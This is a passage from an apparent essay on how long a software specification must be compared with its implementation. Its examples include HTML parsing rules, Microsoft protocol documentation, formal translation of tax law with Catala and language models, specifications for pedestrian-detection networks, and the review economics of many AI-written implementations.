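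The current version, WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, comes from the group that maintains the HTML standard. It describes a step-by-step algorithm with two stages. The first has 84 states and splits the text into tags and characters. The second has 21 modes and arranges these pieces in a tree. One of its examples is a table with a misplaced tag for bold text:

```
<table><b><tr><td>aaa</td></tr>bbb</table>ccc
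```

HTML doesn't allow `<b>` directly inside a table, so the parser moves it in front of the table. It also moves "bbb", which is in the table but not in a cell. Nothing has closed the `<b>` tag, so it applies to both "bbb" and "ccc". A visitor sees a bold "bbb", then the table with a plain "aaa" in its cell, then a bold "ccc". Spaces in place of "bbb" would have stayed in the table. WHATWG calls error handling in tables "for historical reasons, especially strange".

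Some details are as arbitrary as the constants in the Message Authenticator Algorithm. If a paragraph opens four identical bold tags and closes none, the parser reopens only three of them in the next paragraph, and every browser has to implement that limit.

The standard's text on parsing has about 268,000 characters. 2ality (2011) quotes the developers of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, who put their code for the two stages at more than 10,000 lines, or roughly 300,000 characters at 30 characters a line. The comparison is crude, because the standard includes examples and explanations, while WebKit's code is built for speed. But it gives no sign that the specification is much shorter than a clean parser. Hickson (2006) found it quite easy to write a test implementation and ran it on several gigabytes of HTML. One would expect writing it to be easy if the specification is already a procedure.

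A much shorter specification could cover only correct pages and let browsers decide how to handle the rest. Hickson refused to do this because browsers would again have treated the same page differently. The standard permits a parser to stop at the first error, but *The HTML parser*, another chapter of the book, reports that no browser does so. A browser that stopped would have few users. In 2025, Meiert checked the home pages of 200 of the most visited websites and found HTML errors on all of them, though some may not affect parsing.

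The standard has been useful despite its length. One WebKit developer had doubted that anyone could capture the complexity accurately, but van Kesteren (2010) reports in *Notes on HTML5 Parser History* that WebKit soon fixed a bug just by following the draft. Developers of new browsers no longer had to reverse engineer the old ones.

### Documenting Windows after the fact

In 2002, Microsoft agreed in an antitrust settlement to make certain Windows protocols available to other companies so that, for example, a Unix server could share files with Windows computers. Microsoft had already released the software, and some of the original developers had left. In *Microsoft's Protocol Documentation Program*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineers Wolfgang Grieskamp and Nico Kicillof describe how Microsoft tested the resulting 30,000 pages of documentation, which comprised more than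 250 documents.

Testers extracted the requirements by hand, many hundreds for a typical protocol and thousands for some. For many of the protocols, they then built a model from the requirements, generated tests from the model and ran them against Windows. If a document required one reply and Windows gave another, they usually corrected the document, because customers were already using the software. Microsoft trained hundreds of testers in China and India for this work, and each needed about a month to become productive. Generating tests from models took 42 percent less effort than the traditional method.

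The documentation has kept growing. Microsoft (2008) announced more than 44,000 pages, including protocols for Office, SharePoint and Exchange. Galatzer (2026), in *Intro to Interop*, reports more than 100,000 pages, which AI agents update monthly under human direction. Some of this growth comes from covering more products.

These page counts show how much a person would have to read to know what a compatible server must do. They can't be turned into a ratio of specification to program, because the documents are in English, follow a fixed template, and cover only what crosses the network. Reading them wouldn't be enough to find the mistakes, because a reviewer can check a rule that records how Windows happens to reply only against Windows, with no equivalent of the official table used to check a pay rate.

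### Complexity from the task and from history

To separate behavior the task requires from behavior kept for compatibility, we can ask whether a new system for the same task would need it if the system had no existing users. A spreadsheet needs a rule for leap years, but not the exception that treats 1900 as one. A transport protocol has to deal with lost messages, but it doesn't need three operating systems to differ in 260 places. A browser needs some response to a malformed page, but an error message would be enough if there were no existing pages.

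Brooks counted the need to conform to other people's systems as essential complexity, because redesigning one program can't remove it. This is right for the developers of a single browser, but the owners of all browsers and websites could remove the repair rules by acting together. The lower limit on specifications doesn't depend on why behavior is required, since behavior that old clients need raises M in the same way as behavior that the task needs. The detail can't be reduced as long as those clients have to keep working.

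Versioning keeps the old behavior for old clients and gives new clients cleaner behavior. For example, if the declaration at the start of an HTML page is missing or malformed, the browser switches to "quirks mode", which preserves old behavior. But the specification then has to contain both modes and the rule for choosing between them.

Excel has a second date system, which counts from January 1, 1904 and so avoids the error about 1900. July 5, 1998 is day 34,519 in this system and day 35,981 in the other. A program that confuses the two systems gets dates wrong by four years and a day. According to Microsoft's *Differences between the 1900 and the 1904 date system in Excel*, Excel for Macintosh used to default to the 1904 system but now defaults to the 1900 system. Excel still has to support both.

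Versioning also requires knowing which behavior needs a switch. One of Chen's readers wanted Windows to use the new critical sections only for programs that declared themselves ready. Chen replied that calling a function to check for this would itself disturb the leftover memory. The reader answered that Windows could check before the program starts, which would avoid that problem. But another reader pointed out that almost any change to Windows can alter leftover memory, so nearly every change would need its own declaration.

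Deprecation means announcing that a behavior will disappear and later removing it. This shortens the specification but breaks any client that nobody has updated. In *HTML Violations and Where to Find Them*, Hantke and Stock ask whether browsers could stop tolerating HTML errors, because attackers can exploit the way browsers repair them. For example, a website may check a visitor's comment for hidden scripts and find none, and then the browser's repair turns part of the comment into a script. Meiert's results suggest that rejecting every error at once would break most of the web, although browsers might be able to drop a few rarely needed repairs.

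A translation layer converts between old clients and a new system. For example, a new spreadsheet program could use a correct calendar and adjust the dates in old Excel files when it opens them. Excel's rule that 1900 is a leap year would then move into the converter. The converter would also have to find and correct formulas that calculate with day numbers. The total specification doesn't get shorter, but people who review the main program can skip the converter, and its owners can delete it once nobody has old files.

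A new design with no old clients avoids the old behavior completely. Bishop and colleagues helped the designers of an experimental optical network specify a new protocol for controlling access to it. They checked the protocol's design and hardware simulations against the specification with relatively little effort. As van Kesteren puts it, "there is no starting over with the web," so the web's developers never had this option.

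### Rewriting old systems with AI

AI makes it easier to write a replacement for an old system, but the replacement still has to work with existing clients. The evidence that the Lean version of zlib behaved like the original came from the library's existing tests, which cover only the cases someone thought to test.

The owners could instead require a proof that the new program always gives the same outputs as the old one. The specification would then be at least as long as the old program, but nobody would have to read it if years of use had already shown that the old program was acceptable. This requirement would preserve all accidental behaviors, even those nobody depends on, as well as faults such as the one that let Dubray's payment software accept a partial payment as full. To correct such a fault, somebody would have to notice it, decide that no client needs it and write down an exception.

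## Tax and billing rules

Tax rules are required behavior from the start because a legislature enacts them, unlike Excel's leap-year error, which became required because people came to depend on it. The legislature chooses the rates, thresholds, exceptions and dates, and programmers can rarely derive these from a shorter principle. Tax and billing are therefore the clearest case of a lower limit on the length of specifications.

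### Numbers that people chose

The United States limits how much people can deduct from their taxable income for state and local taxes. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, print a formal version of the 2025 rule, which amounts to this:

```
limit = max(10000, 40000 - 0.30 * max(0, income - 500000))
```

A taxpayer with an income of $550,000 can deduct up to $25,000. The limit starts to fall at $500,000 instead of $450,000 only because the law sets that threshold. But the three dollar amounts in the law are all half as large for married people who file separate returns, so a specification can cover these taxpayers with one more rule instead of three more numbers.

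Bills contain similar details. Enim (2026), the social insurance body for French seafarers, publishes a table for charging social contributions on pensions. The rate depends on a household's income and on its number of "parts", which grows with the size of the family. The table gives the income at which each rate begins:

| | 4.3 percent | 7.4 percent | 9.1 percent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First part | €13,048 | €17,057 | €26,472 |
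| Each extra quarter part | €1,742 | €2,278 | €3,533 |
| Each extra half part | €3,484 | €4,555 | €7,066 |

Doubling the quarter-part figure of €2,278 gives €4,556, which is €1 more than the half-part figure of €4,555. A program that used the doubled figure could charge a household with one and a half parts 4.3 percent instead of 7.4 percent. Dividing the half-part figures by two and rounding up gives all three quarter-part figures, but that rule takes about as much text as the three numbers it replaces, and reviewers could no longer simply compare the specification with the official table.

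The dates in tax rules are also arbitrary. The French tax authority's website, impots.gouv.fr, lists an income tax exemption until December 31, 2026, for workers who exchange days off for pay. New rules for shares that managers receive as part of their pay apply to sales on or after February 15, 2025.

Larger rule sets contain many such decisions. *Catala*, a paper about a programming language for law (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), reports that French military pay involves 174 bonuses and supplements. Some military families received paychecks of three cents, and the state had to scrap the payroll system after three attempts to modernize its software. If the amounts and conditions of the bonuses are unrelated to one another, the counting argument applies to them as it does to the shipping tariffs.

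### The French income tax program

The French tax authority calculates income tax from rules written in M, a language it designed in 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, counted 92,000 lines of M in 48 files for the 2018 version. The authority's compiler turned the rules into 535,000 lines of C. Another 35,000 lines of C, written by hand and never published, ran the rules several times with different inputs, for example to show taxpayers the effect of a reform. (The *Catala* paper gives lower figures, 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 of handwritten C, without explaining the difference.)

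The authority's programmers can write M rules in any order because the compiler determines which results depend on which others. M already leaves out the order of calculation, as a specification would. The generated C is almost six times as long as the M, but it is not a clean implementation, because the compiler generates two calculations for every rule, one for whether the result is blank and one for its value.

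Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko wrote a new compiler, called Mlang. They first had to find out exactly what M programs mean, which took more than a year. In M, an entry that the taxpayer leaves blank differs from zero. Adding zero to a blank entry gives zero, but multiplying it by one leaves it blank. Rounding is unusual too:

```
round(x) = floor(x + 0.50005)      for positive x
```

An intermediate result of 10.49996 becomes 11, whereas ordinary rounding would give 10. A replacement that must always agree with the old program needs the same constant.

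Mlang can also measure how much of the program a particular use requires. The researchers choose the outputs they want and the inputs a taxpayer may fill in. Mlang then removes every calculation that can't affect those outputs and simplifies the rest.

| Use | Inputs | Outputs | Instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 2,459 | 10,411 | 129,683 |
| All inputs, main results only | 2,459 | 11 | 99,922 |
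| The authority's simplified simulator | 228 | 11 | 4,172 |
| Marital status and salaries only | 3 | 1 | 553 |

Reducing the outputs to 11 removes less than a quarter of the instructions, but restricting the inputs as well removes nearly all of them. Most of the program therefore handles circumstances that never come up in a simple return.

A specification for only the simple returns would be short but incomplete for a tax authority. The guide to Catala recommends that a public program cover every situation the law describes, because automating only the simple cases confuses both the public and officials.

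Better simplification might reduce the full count of 129,683 instructions further, so that count is not a lower limit. Without any simplification, the count is 656,020, probably in part because the compiler inserts a new copy of the rules each time the surrounding code runs them.

### One exception in three forms

Catala is a language for translating statutes into programs. A lawyer and a programmer work through the law together and place the code for each paragraph directly below its text. The language is based on default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies.

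Merigoux and colleagues use Section 121 of the US tax code as their main example. It lets people who sell their home keep part of the gain tax-free. In simpler words, two of its paragraphs provide:

```
(1)    The tax-free gain may not exceed $250,000.
(2)(A) On a joint return, replace $250,000 with $500,000 if
       (i)   either spouse has owned the home for long enough,
       (ii)  both spouses have lived in it for long enough, and
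       (iii) neither has used this rule for another sale
             in the past two years.
```

A simplified version in the style of Catala looks like this:

```
definition cap equals $250,000

exception definition cap under condition
    joint_return
    and (owned_1 or owned_2)
    and used_1 and used_2
    and not recent_1 and not recent_2
consequence equals $500,000
```

And here is ordinary code:

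```
if (joint_return
        and (owned_1 or owned_2)
        and used_1 and used_2
        and not recent_1 and not recent_2):
    cap = 500000
else:
    cap = 250000
```

The two paragraphs are about 80 words long in the statute. Not counting indentation, the Catala-style version has about 190 characters and the ordinary code about 130. The conditions are identical in both and take up about 90 characters. The Catala-style version is longer because of its keywords, which lawyers told the designers make it easier to read.

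To find the value of `cap`, a Catala program follows these rules:

```
two or more exceptions apply:   stop with an error
exactly one applies:            use its value
none applies:                   use the general rule,
                                if its own condition holds
```

An exception can have exceptions of its own, which the program handles in the same way.

Catala lets a programmer write rules in the order statutes usually give them, with the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. For example, paragraph (4) of Section 121 also allows $500,000 for an unmarried person who sells within two years of a spouse's death, if the couple met the conditions in (2)(A) just before the death. A Catala programmer adds this as another exception below paragraph (4), instead of finding and changing the existing `if` as in the ordinary code. If two exceptions conflict,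 the Catala program stops, while a chain of `if` statements would use the first one without warning. But both programs still have to include the conditions and the amounts.

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the French rules for family benefits, which come from 27 articles of law and several executive orders. The translation has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and contains 83 definitions and rules. An existing Python version in OpenFisca, a public model of French taxes and benefits, has 365 lines without the law, so the two counts can't be compared directly. Comparing the programs showed that the Python version wrongly omitted an exception that nobody could have inferred from the purpose of the benefits. In French overseas territories, the income cap on benefits doesn't apply to families with one child.

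Reviewers of a Catala program don't need to read the code the compiler generates from it, and Merigoux and colleagues proved the most delicate step of that translation correct. Reviewing the Catala text is still difficult. In one study, 18 French law students with no programming experience read a Catala version of part of Section 121 in which the researchers had reversed a comparison, writing ≥ for ≤. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this result encouraging after a two-hour course and noted that the students didn't know American tax law.

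### Requirements that compare taxpayers

Some useful requirements for tax software contain no rates at all. Tizpaz-Niari (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, starts from the problem that testers have no explicit specification and can't easily find out the right tax for an arbitrary return. But US tax law follows precedent, so a tester can judge the result for one taxpayer by comparing it with the results for similar taxpayers. Requirements that relate several runs of a program in this way are called metamorphic relations. Simple examples might be:

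```
x and y differ only in name
        implies   tax(x) = tax(y)

y is the same as x but has a larger deductible gift
        implies   tax(y) ≤ tax(x)
```

A tester can check both relations on thousands of random returns without knowing the right tax for any of them. But a program that charges no tax satisfies both, and so does one that uses a rate of 12 percent where the law requires 11.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, 2025) extends the idea to comparisons across a series of similar taxpayers. For instance, each additional $1,000 of income within a tax bracket should add the same amount of tax. Checking this would expose a program that changes the rate partway through a bracket, but not one that uses the wrong rate throughout. The tester also has to know where the bracket begins and ends, so the specification still has to include the thresholds.

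The same thing happens with the exception that OpenFisca lacked. A relation could expose the error by requiring that one-child families in overseas territories receive the same benefit at any income. But that relation is the missing rule, so someone who knew to write it would have known to put it in the program.

### Deciding what the statute means

Tax software needs a specification besides the statute, because a proof checker can't use a statute written in ordinary language and people often disagree about what it requires. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity. A sentence may have several grammatical readings, for example because of unclear punctuation around "and" and "or". Separate articles may give different amounts for the same quantity, or leave unclear which to apply first. And legislators may deliberately leave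 a term open to interpretation.

In court, each side can argue for its own interpretation until a judge decides. A tax program has to apply one interpretation to everybody and be ready by the filing deadline, usually before any court has ruled on a new provision, so officials or private lawyers choose the interpretation. Merigoux suggests that a special court could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, with these rulings carrying less authority than rulings on real cases.

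A decision about how to interpret a tax rule may take very little text to write down. Section 121 requires people to have owned and used their home for two years, and a regulation defines this as 730 days. The periods of ownership and use don't have to overlap, which the statute leaves implicit. Each point adds only a few characters to a formal specification, but somebody has to notice the question and know enough law to answer it.

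French agencies usually divide this work. Lawyers write a detailed description in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. Staff at one agency told Merigoux and colleagues that programmers spent hours on the phone with lawyers because the description was unclear or insufficient.

Some laws require a result without prescribing how to calculate it. France's university admissions system, Parcoursup, must ensure that each university admits at least a certain percentage of students with state scholarships. This requirement can be stated in one sentence, while the algorithm that satisfies it is fairly complex. Income tax law prescribes the calculation, though legislators can add a broader aim. One article of the French social security code makes family benefits depend on income and the number of children, and another gives the formula. Merigoux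 proposes proving that formulas agree with such aims. The proof would be easy here, but it would also succeed for a formula with the wrong amounts.

### Language models that translate law into code

Language models can do much of the translation from law to code. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggests that better models could eventually turn entire legal systems into program logic, though the result would not be much shorter than the law. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o turned 13 state laws on data breaches into Python structures that keep the nesting and cross-references of the original. Software can search and test these structures, but they preserve the law's detail.

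*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) collected 591 French provisions with their Catala translations and tested models on 89 of them. The best models, trained on other examples from the collection, wrote grammatically valid code for 93.3 percent of the test provisions. The researchers measured how closely the code resembled the human translation, not whether it calculated the right amounts. One model left out an exception that the provision introduced with the French word for "except". Models also invented dates. Some dates in the human translations were missing from the provisions, so a translator would have had to get them from another source.

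Newer models do much better, at least with tax forms, whose instructions already settle many questions of interpretation. Han and colleagues had a model write a separate function for each calculated box on a form. They ran the functions on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value. The finished program from GPT-6 correctly calculated every return in a separate set prepared by accountants. When GPT-6 calculated the returns with web search but without writing a program, it got 66 percent right.

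The translation has more than 10,000 lines of Lean, while OpenTaxSolver has 16,060 lines of C. These figures are a poor guide to how much shorter a specification could be than code. The languages differ, the two may not cover exactly the same forms, and the C presumably includes code for reading and printing returns. More importantly, the Lean text is also a program that calculates each box step by step. The 26 forms have 1,847 boxes, of which taxpayers fill in 1,021. The longest chain of calculations has 30 steps, and a reviewer would have to check each step against the instructions.

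The perfect score also leaves part of the program untested, because the accountants' returns exercise only about 73 percent of its branches. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 boxes from a version by Claude Opus 5.5 and had Claude Code try to prove each function equivalent to a reference implementation. It proved 43 of them equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. The researchers inspected these seven by hand and found that six were errors by Opus. In the seventh, the reference implementation gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000, where the official instructions specify $200,000.

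## Perception components

However long a tax code is, somebody has written it down, and a reviewer can compare a program with it. Nobody has written an equivalent text for the part of a car's software that recognizes pedestrians. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki treat such a detector as a function from camera images to answers:

```
Pedestrian:  PixelArray → {yes, no}
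```

A full specification would have to determine, for every possible array of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian, though it could leave the answer open for images so dark or blurred that people would accept either. It would need a rule, because there are too many possible images to list the answers. A color image of only 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 2^64,896 such images.

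### Definitions that need more definitions

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and changes it to "person" to match what engineers want, since a car must also avoid people in wheelchairs. But neither definition provides a rule for detecting pedestrians, because the detector receives pixels and neither relates pixels to people.

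Salay and Czarnecki try a more detailed description, in which an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian. They can write this in formal logic, but the formula uses "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", which nobody can define in terms of pixels either.

The same problem affects other machines that rely on learned perception. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal specifications for them an open challenge. Before engineers can write a rule about a robot's gripper dropping an object, they may need to build a component that recognizes when an object has been dropped.

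*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what the requirements for a pedestrian detector should cover: people's poses and activities, their clothing, the lighting, how much of a person is hidden, and the distance at which the car must detect them. The list helps engineers collect suitable test images, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular image contains a person.

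### A long specification or none

The best available descriptions are people's judgments, labeled data sets and trained networks. People can judge most images but can't write down how they do it. A labeled data set gives answers only for its own images. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls training data an implicit specification and adds that someone has to check that it is correct and complete. A trained network gives an answer for every image, but using it as the specification would define its mistakes as correct behavior, as with the recorded errors in Dubray's payment software.

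A requirement based on labels can still be a bad one. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) offers a possible definition of safe detection, in which the box the network draws must strictly contain the labeled box around the pedestrian. A network that always draws one box just inside the edges of the image would nearly always satisfy this definition.

All this shows that a specification is missing, but not that it would be long. People's judgments about all images of a given size would fill a finite table, so that table has some Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody knows whether it is large or small. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers use machine learning for such tasks because they can't specify them clearly. That is some evidence that no short set of rules exists, but people may just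 have failed to find one. Perception also lacks a clean implementation that a reviewer could read instead of a specification, and with both missing, their lengths can't be compared in the usual way.

The size of a trained network is no substitute for a measure of the behavior required of it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that recognize German traffic signs. One has 905,120 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is right 95.28 percent of the time. Another has 1,005,584 parameters but is right 81.54 percent of the time, perhaps because it works with smaller images and allows each parameter only two values.

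A network can also grow without changing what it does, for example if somebody adds two neurons whose effects cancel out. One set of problems in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that replaces a network with one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. A network's size therefore gives at most an upper limit on the complexity of the function it computes. That function includes the network's mistakes, so the limit doesn't apply to the complexity of the task.

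### Robustness to small changes

Most proofs about vision networks concern local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a particular image leave the answer the same. If x is the image, F(x) the answer and r the permitted amount of change, then:

```
F(x') = F(x)   for every image x' with |x' - x| < r
```

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a method that calculates r. Suppose the network computes a score f(x) and answers yes if it is positive. If the score changes by at most K times the distance between two images, the answer can't change within

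```
r = |f(x)| / K
```

For example, a 52-by-52 image with brightness values scaled between 0 and 1, a score of 0.5 and a K of 1 has a radius of 0.5. Changing each of the 8,112 brightness values by one step of 1/255 moves the image by about 0.35, so the answer stays the same. Changing them all by two steps moves it by about 0.71, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson applied this method to image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. Another method, randomized smoothing, runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and derives a radius from how often the most common answer appears. This can take a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) cites more than 1,500 GPU hours to certify 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image.

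Proofs about object detectors, which must locate objects as well as recognize them, are less advanced. The detector in the 2026 competition takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and its designers replaced the main part of a standard network with a much smaller one. *LipSSD* (2026) says formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detection models and data sets.

Even with better tools, robustness would be an incomplete specification, because a detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust. Researchers exclude such a detector by counting only images that the network also classifies correctly, but this requires labels and covers only the neighborhoods of labeled images. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that formal verification of networks focuses on such local properties and can't guarantee correctness in general.

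Small pixel changes are also a poor description of what happens on a road. If a car moves half a meter, nearly every pixel may change, even though a few numbers can describe the movement. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore calculates the images that geometric changes can produce and uses them in the proof.

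### Human ability as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues allow much larger changes. Their principle is that if a distortion doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's. One of their two requirements compares accuracy:

```
accuracy on images with visual change ≤ t   ≥   accuracy on the original images
```

Visual change is a score from 0 to 1, based on established measures of how people perceive image quality. The threshold t comes from an experiment in which about 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and judged whether they contained a car. Each image had one of eight distortions, such as frost, blur or noise. People's accuracy held until visual change reached 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for random color changes.

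None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, though some came close. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.53 to 99.08 percent.

The requirement is short, with one formula and one threshold for each distortion. But the thresholds apply only to the kind of images used in the experiment. For a set of low-resolution images, the threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The formula also depends on labels, which a reviewer would have to trust or check. It only compares two accuracies, so a classifier that always answers "no car" can meet it by being equally bad on both sets of images.

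The second requirement compares the network's outputs before and after the distortion, so it needs no labels. The classifier that never detects a car also satisfies this requirement.

### Rules that cover part of the concept

Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing down whatever engineers do know about pedestrians, even if it isn't enough to define them. A necessary condition is one that every pedestrian meets:

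```
Pedestrian(I) = yes   implies   the object in I is less than 8 feet tall
```

A car that can measure height can check this rule while driving and reject some false detections. The exact height limit is a judgment, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), about the safety standard for automotive electronics, uses 9 feet in its example. A sufficient condition, like the description with two legs and two arms, specifies what the detector must recognize as a person. It would rule out a detector that never detects anyone, but it requires a definition of "leg".

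Another kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change that should not affect the answer. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of moving the contents of an image one pixel to the right. The exact rule is too strong. If black pixels fill the space on the left, repeating the move eventually produces a completely black image, so every image would need the same answer as a black one. The rule needs an exception for people near the edge of the image, and engineers would have to decide how much of a person must remain visible.

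Engineers can sometimes avoid using the concept of a pedestrian. If a car only needs to avoid collisions, it can treat every obstacle as something not to hit. Salay and Czarnecki consider obstacle detection completely specifiable, and engineers can program it using radar and laser sensors. A learned pedestrian detector can still improve the car's driving, as long as safety doesn't depend on it. This approach fails when a collision is unavoidable and the car must choose to hit an obstacle that isn't a person.

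### Perception contracts

A controller can often tolerate some perception error. Suppose a car needs 30 meters to stop and brakes as soon as the estimated distance to a pedestrian falls to 40 meters. Ignoring delays, the car stops in time if the estimate is never more than 10 meters too high. We can state this requirement in one line without referring to pixels.

A perception contract generalizes this idea. Let x be the true state of the system, such as its position and speed, and let e be the environment, such as the light and weather. The perception software produces an estimate h(x, e), and the contract gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things:

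```
conformance:   h(x, e) is in M(x), for all states and environments covered
correctness:   the system stays safe if the controller may receive
               any estimate in M(x)
```

A tool can prove correctness without examining the network, because correctness concerns only the controller and the physics. Li and colleagues could test but not prove conformance, which does concern the network, because their perception software was far beyond what verification tools could handle.

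In one study, a simulated aircraft used a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometers from the touchdown point. The environment varied only in the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. An algorithm fitted a contract to sampled data and removed lighting conditions until it could prove the landing safe. In one excluded range of conditions, the ambient light was nearly normal, but glare from the sun hid the markings that the software needed.

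In 40,000 samples, 92.4 percent of the estimates lay within the contract. For n independent samples and a contract fixed in advance, the true rate is related to the measured one as follows, with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
true rate  ≥  measured rate - sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n))
```

With δ at 0.1 percent, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues fitted the contract to the same samples, so the formula strictly requires new samples. In 30 further simulations, 98.6 percent of the estimates conformed and every landing was safe. Eight of ten simulations under the excluded conditions were unsafe.

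The safety proof assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract, so it doesn't cover the 7.6 percent of samples that didn't conform. The successful simulations are only evidence that most of these errors did no harm.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use contracts while a car is driving. Their method takes the network's estimate, works out which true states could have produced it, and gives the controller the riskiest one. They tested it in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had been unsafe without it. The car stayed safe in 33 of them, and corrected trips took 2.8 percent longer on average. They suggest the other 12 failed because the contract, which they had also learned from data, didn't cover all the network's errors.

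### Specifying the whole car

The main way to avoid defining a pedestrian in pixels is to specify the whole car:

```
at all times, for every person p:   distance(car, p) > 0
```

A parked car satisfies a requirement not to hit anything, so the specification must also require the car to make progress. A reviewer can understand both requirements without knowing anything about images. The proof then includes correct perception as an assumption with a measured failure rate.

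*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents perception as the true environment plus an error, W + ε. Engineers describe only the error, for example how often the car misses an object and how much its distance measurements vary.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of 1,000. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in three given images only one time in a billion. But a dark coat that hides somebody in one image will probably hide them in the next. The proof therefore needs a failure rate for whole encounters, not just for single images, or a description of how errors depend on one another. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that existing safety arguments lacked this connection between a component's performance and the vehicle's safety, and proposed a template for it.

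Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the further problem that a car may encounter conditions unlike those in its tests. They record test runs and calculate a range for the probability of each perception error. A tool then finds the worst case within those ranges and proves that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Finally, they use data from the new environment to estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie within the same ranges. The result is a guarantee inside another:

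```
with confidence 1 - γ:   P(a run is safe) ≥ 1 - β
```

If the new environment differs greatly from the old one, the confidence falls. Peper and colleagues demonstrated the method on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, both far simpler than city traffic.

All these proofs need a model of the world, as do some broader proposals for proving AI systems safe. For a car in a city, the model has to describe how quickly the car can stop on different surfaces, how people move, and how often a child runs out from behind a parked van. The landing study needed only two environmental variables, besides the aircraft's motion, because the researchers chose to study only two. Miao and colleagues likewise let experts choose which factors matter. The safety requirement would still fit on one line, but the model could be very long, and a reviewer would have to check it against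 real streets instead of an official document.

The model can represent a person as just an object with a position, so it doesn't have to define a person in pixels. But to measure how often the detector misses people on real streets, someone still has to decide which recorded images contain people.

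## One specification shared by many AI-written implementations

When several programs implement the same specification, it can save work even if it is longer than any of them, because reviewers have to read it only once. For example, a tax agency, a bank and an accounting firm may each need a program for the same tax rules.

### When a long specification pays for itself

Let s be the cost of reviewing the specification, c the cost of reviewing one implementation and n the number of implementations. Leaving the cost of proofs aside, the specification saves work when

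```
s < n * c,    or equivalently    n > s / c
```

Suppose a complete specification is 1.4 times as long as a clean implementation, and a line of either takes equally long to review. For a single program, reading the code is faster. Reviewing two programs takes twice as long as reviewing one, so the specification saves time once there is a second implementation. A complete rewrite counts as another implementation, because nobody has read the new code.

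The second program may be easier to review than the first, since the reviewer already knows what it should do. If the first review takes 1 unit of effort and each later one takes 0.3, reviewing two programs takes 1.3 units and reviewing three takes 1.6, so the specification starts to save effort at the third program.

Both kinds of text also change. Let u be the yearly cost of reviewing changes to the specification, and v the yearly cost for one implementation. Over T years, and with every implementation at full price again, the specification pays when

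```
n > (s + u*T) / (c + v*T)
```

If 10 percent of each text changes every year, u is 0.14 and v is 0.10, and the right-hand side stays at 1.4. But programmers often change code without changing the required behavior, for example to make it faster. If 30 percent of the code but only 10 percent of the specification changes each year, both will have cost a total of 1.75 after two and a half years. After that, the specification is cheaper even for a single program.

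A shared specification can start out as less work than reviewing the programs and become more work over time. It may change whenever any of the platforms it covers does, while each program changes only with its own platform. If 30 percent of the specification and 10 percent of each program change each year, the specification's advantage lasts less than three years with two programs and about 13 years with three.

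### Why AI leads to more implementations

AI has made it quick and inexpensive to write another implementation of a specification. Emil Stenström spent a couple of months of spare time directing AI agents to build JustHTML, an HTML parser in Python. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) describes producing a JavaScript version in about four hours with eight prompts, while doing other things. The 9,000-line port would have cost $29.41 at OpenAI's usage prices. Versions in OCaml and Swift followed within days.

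People also port software to get properties that the old language lacks. The developers of the Ladybird browser used Claude Code and Codex to translate their JavaScript engine into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to Willison, they started with this component partly because a large public test suite, test262, covers it.

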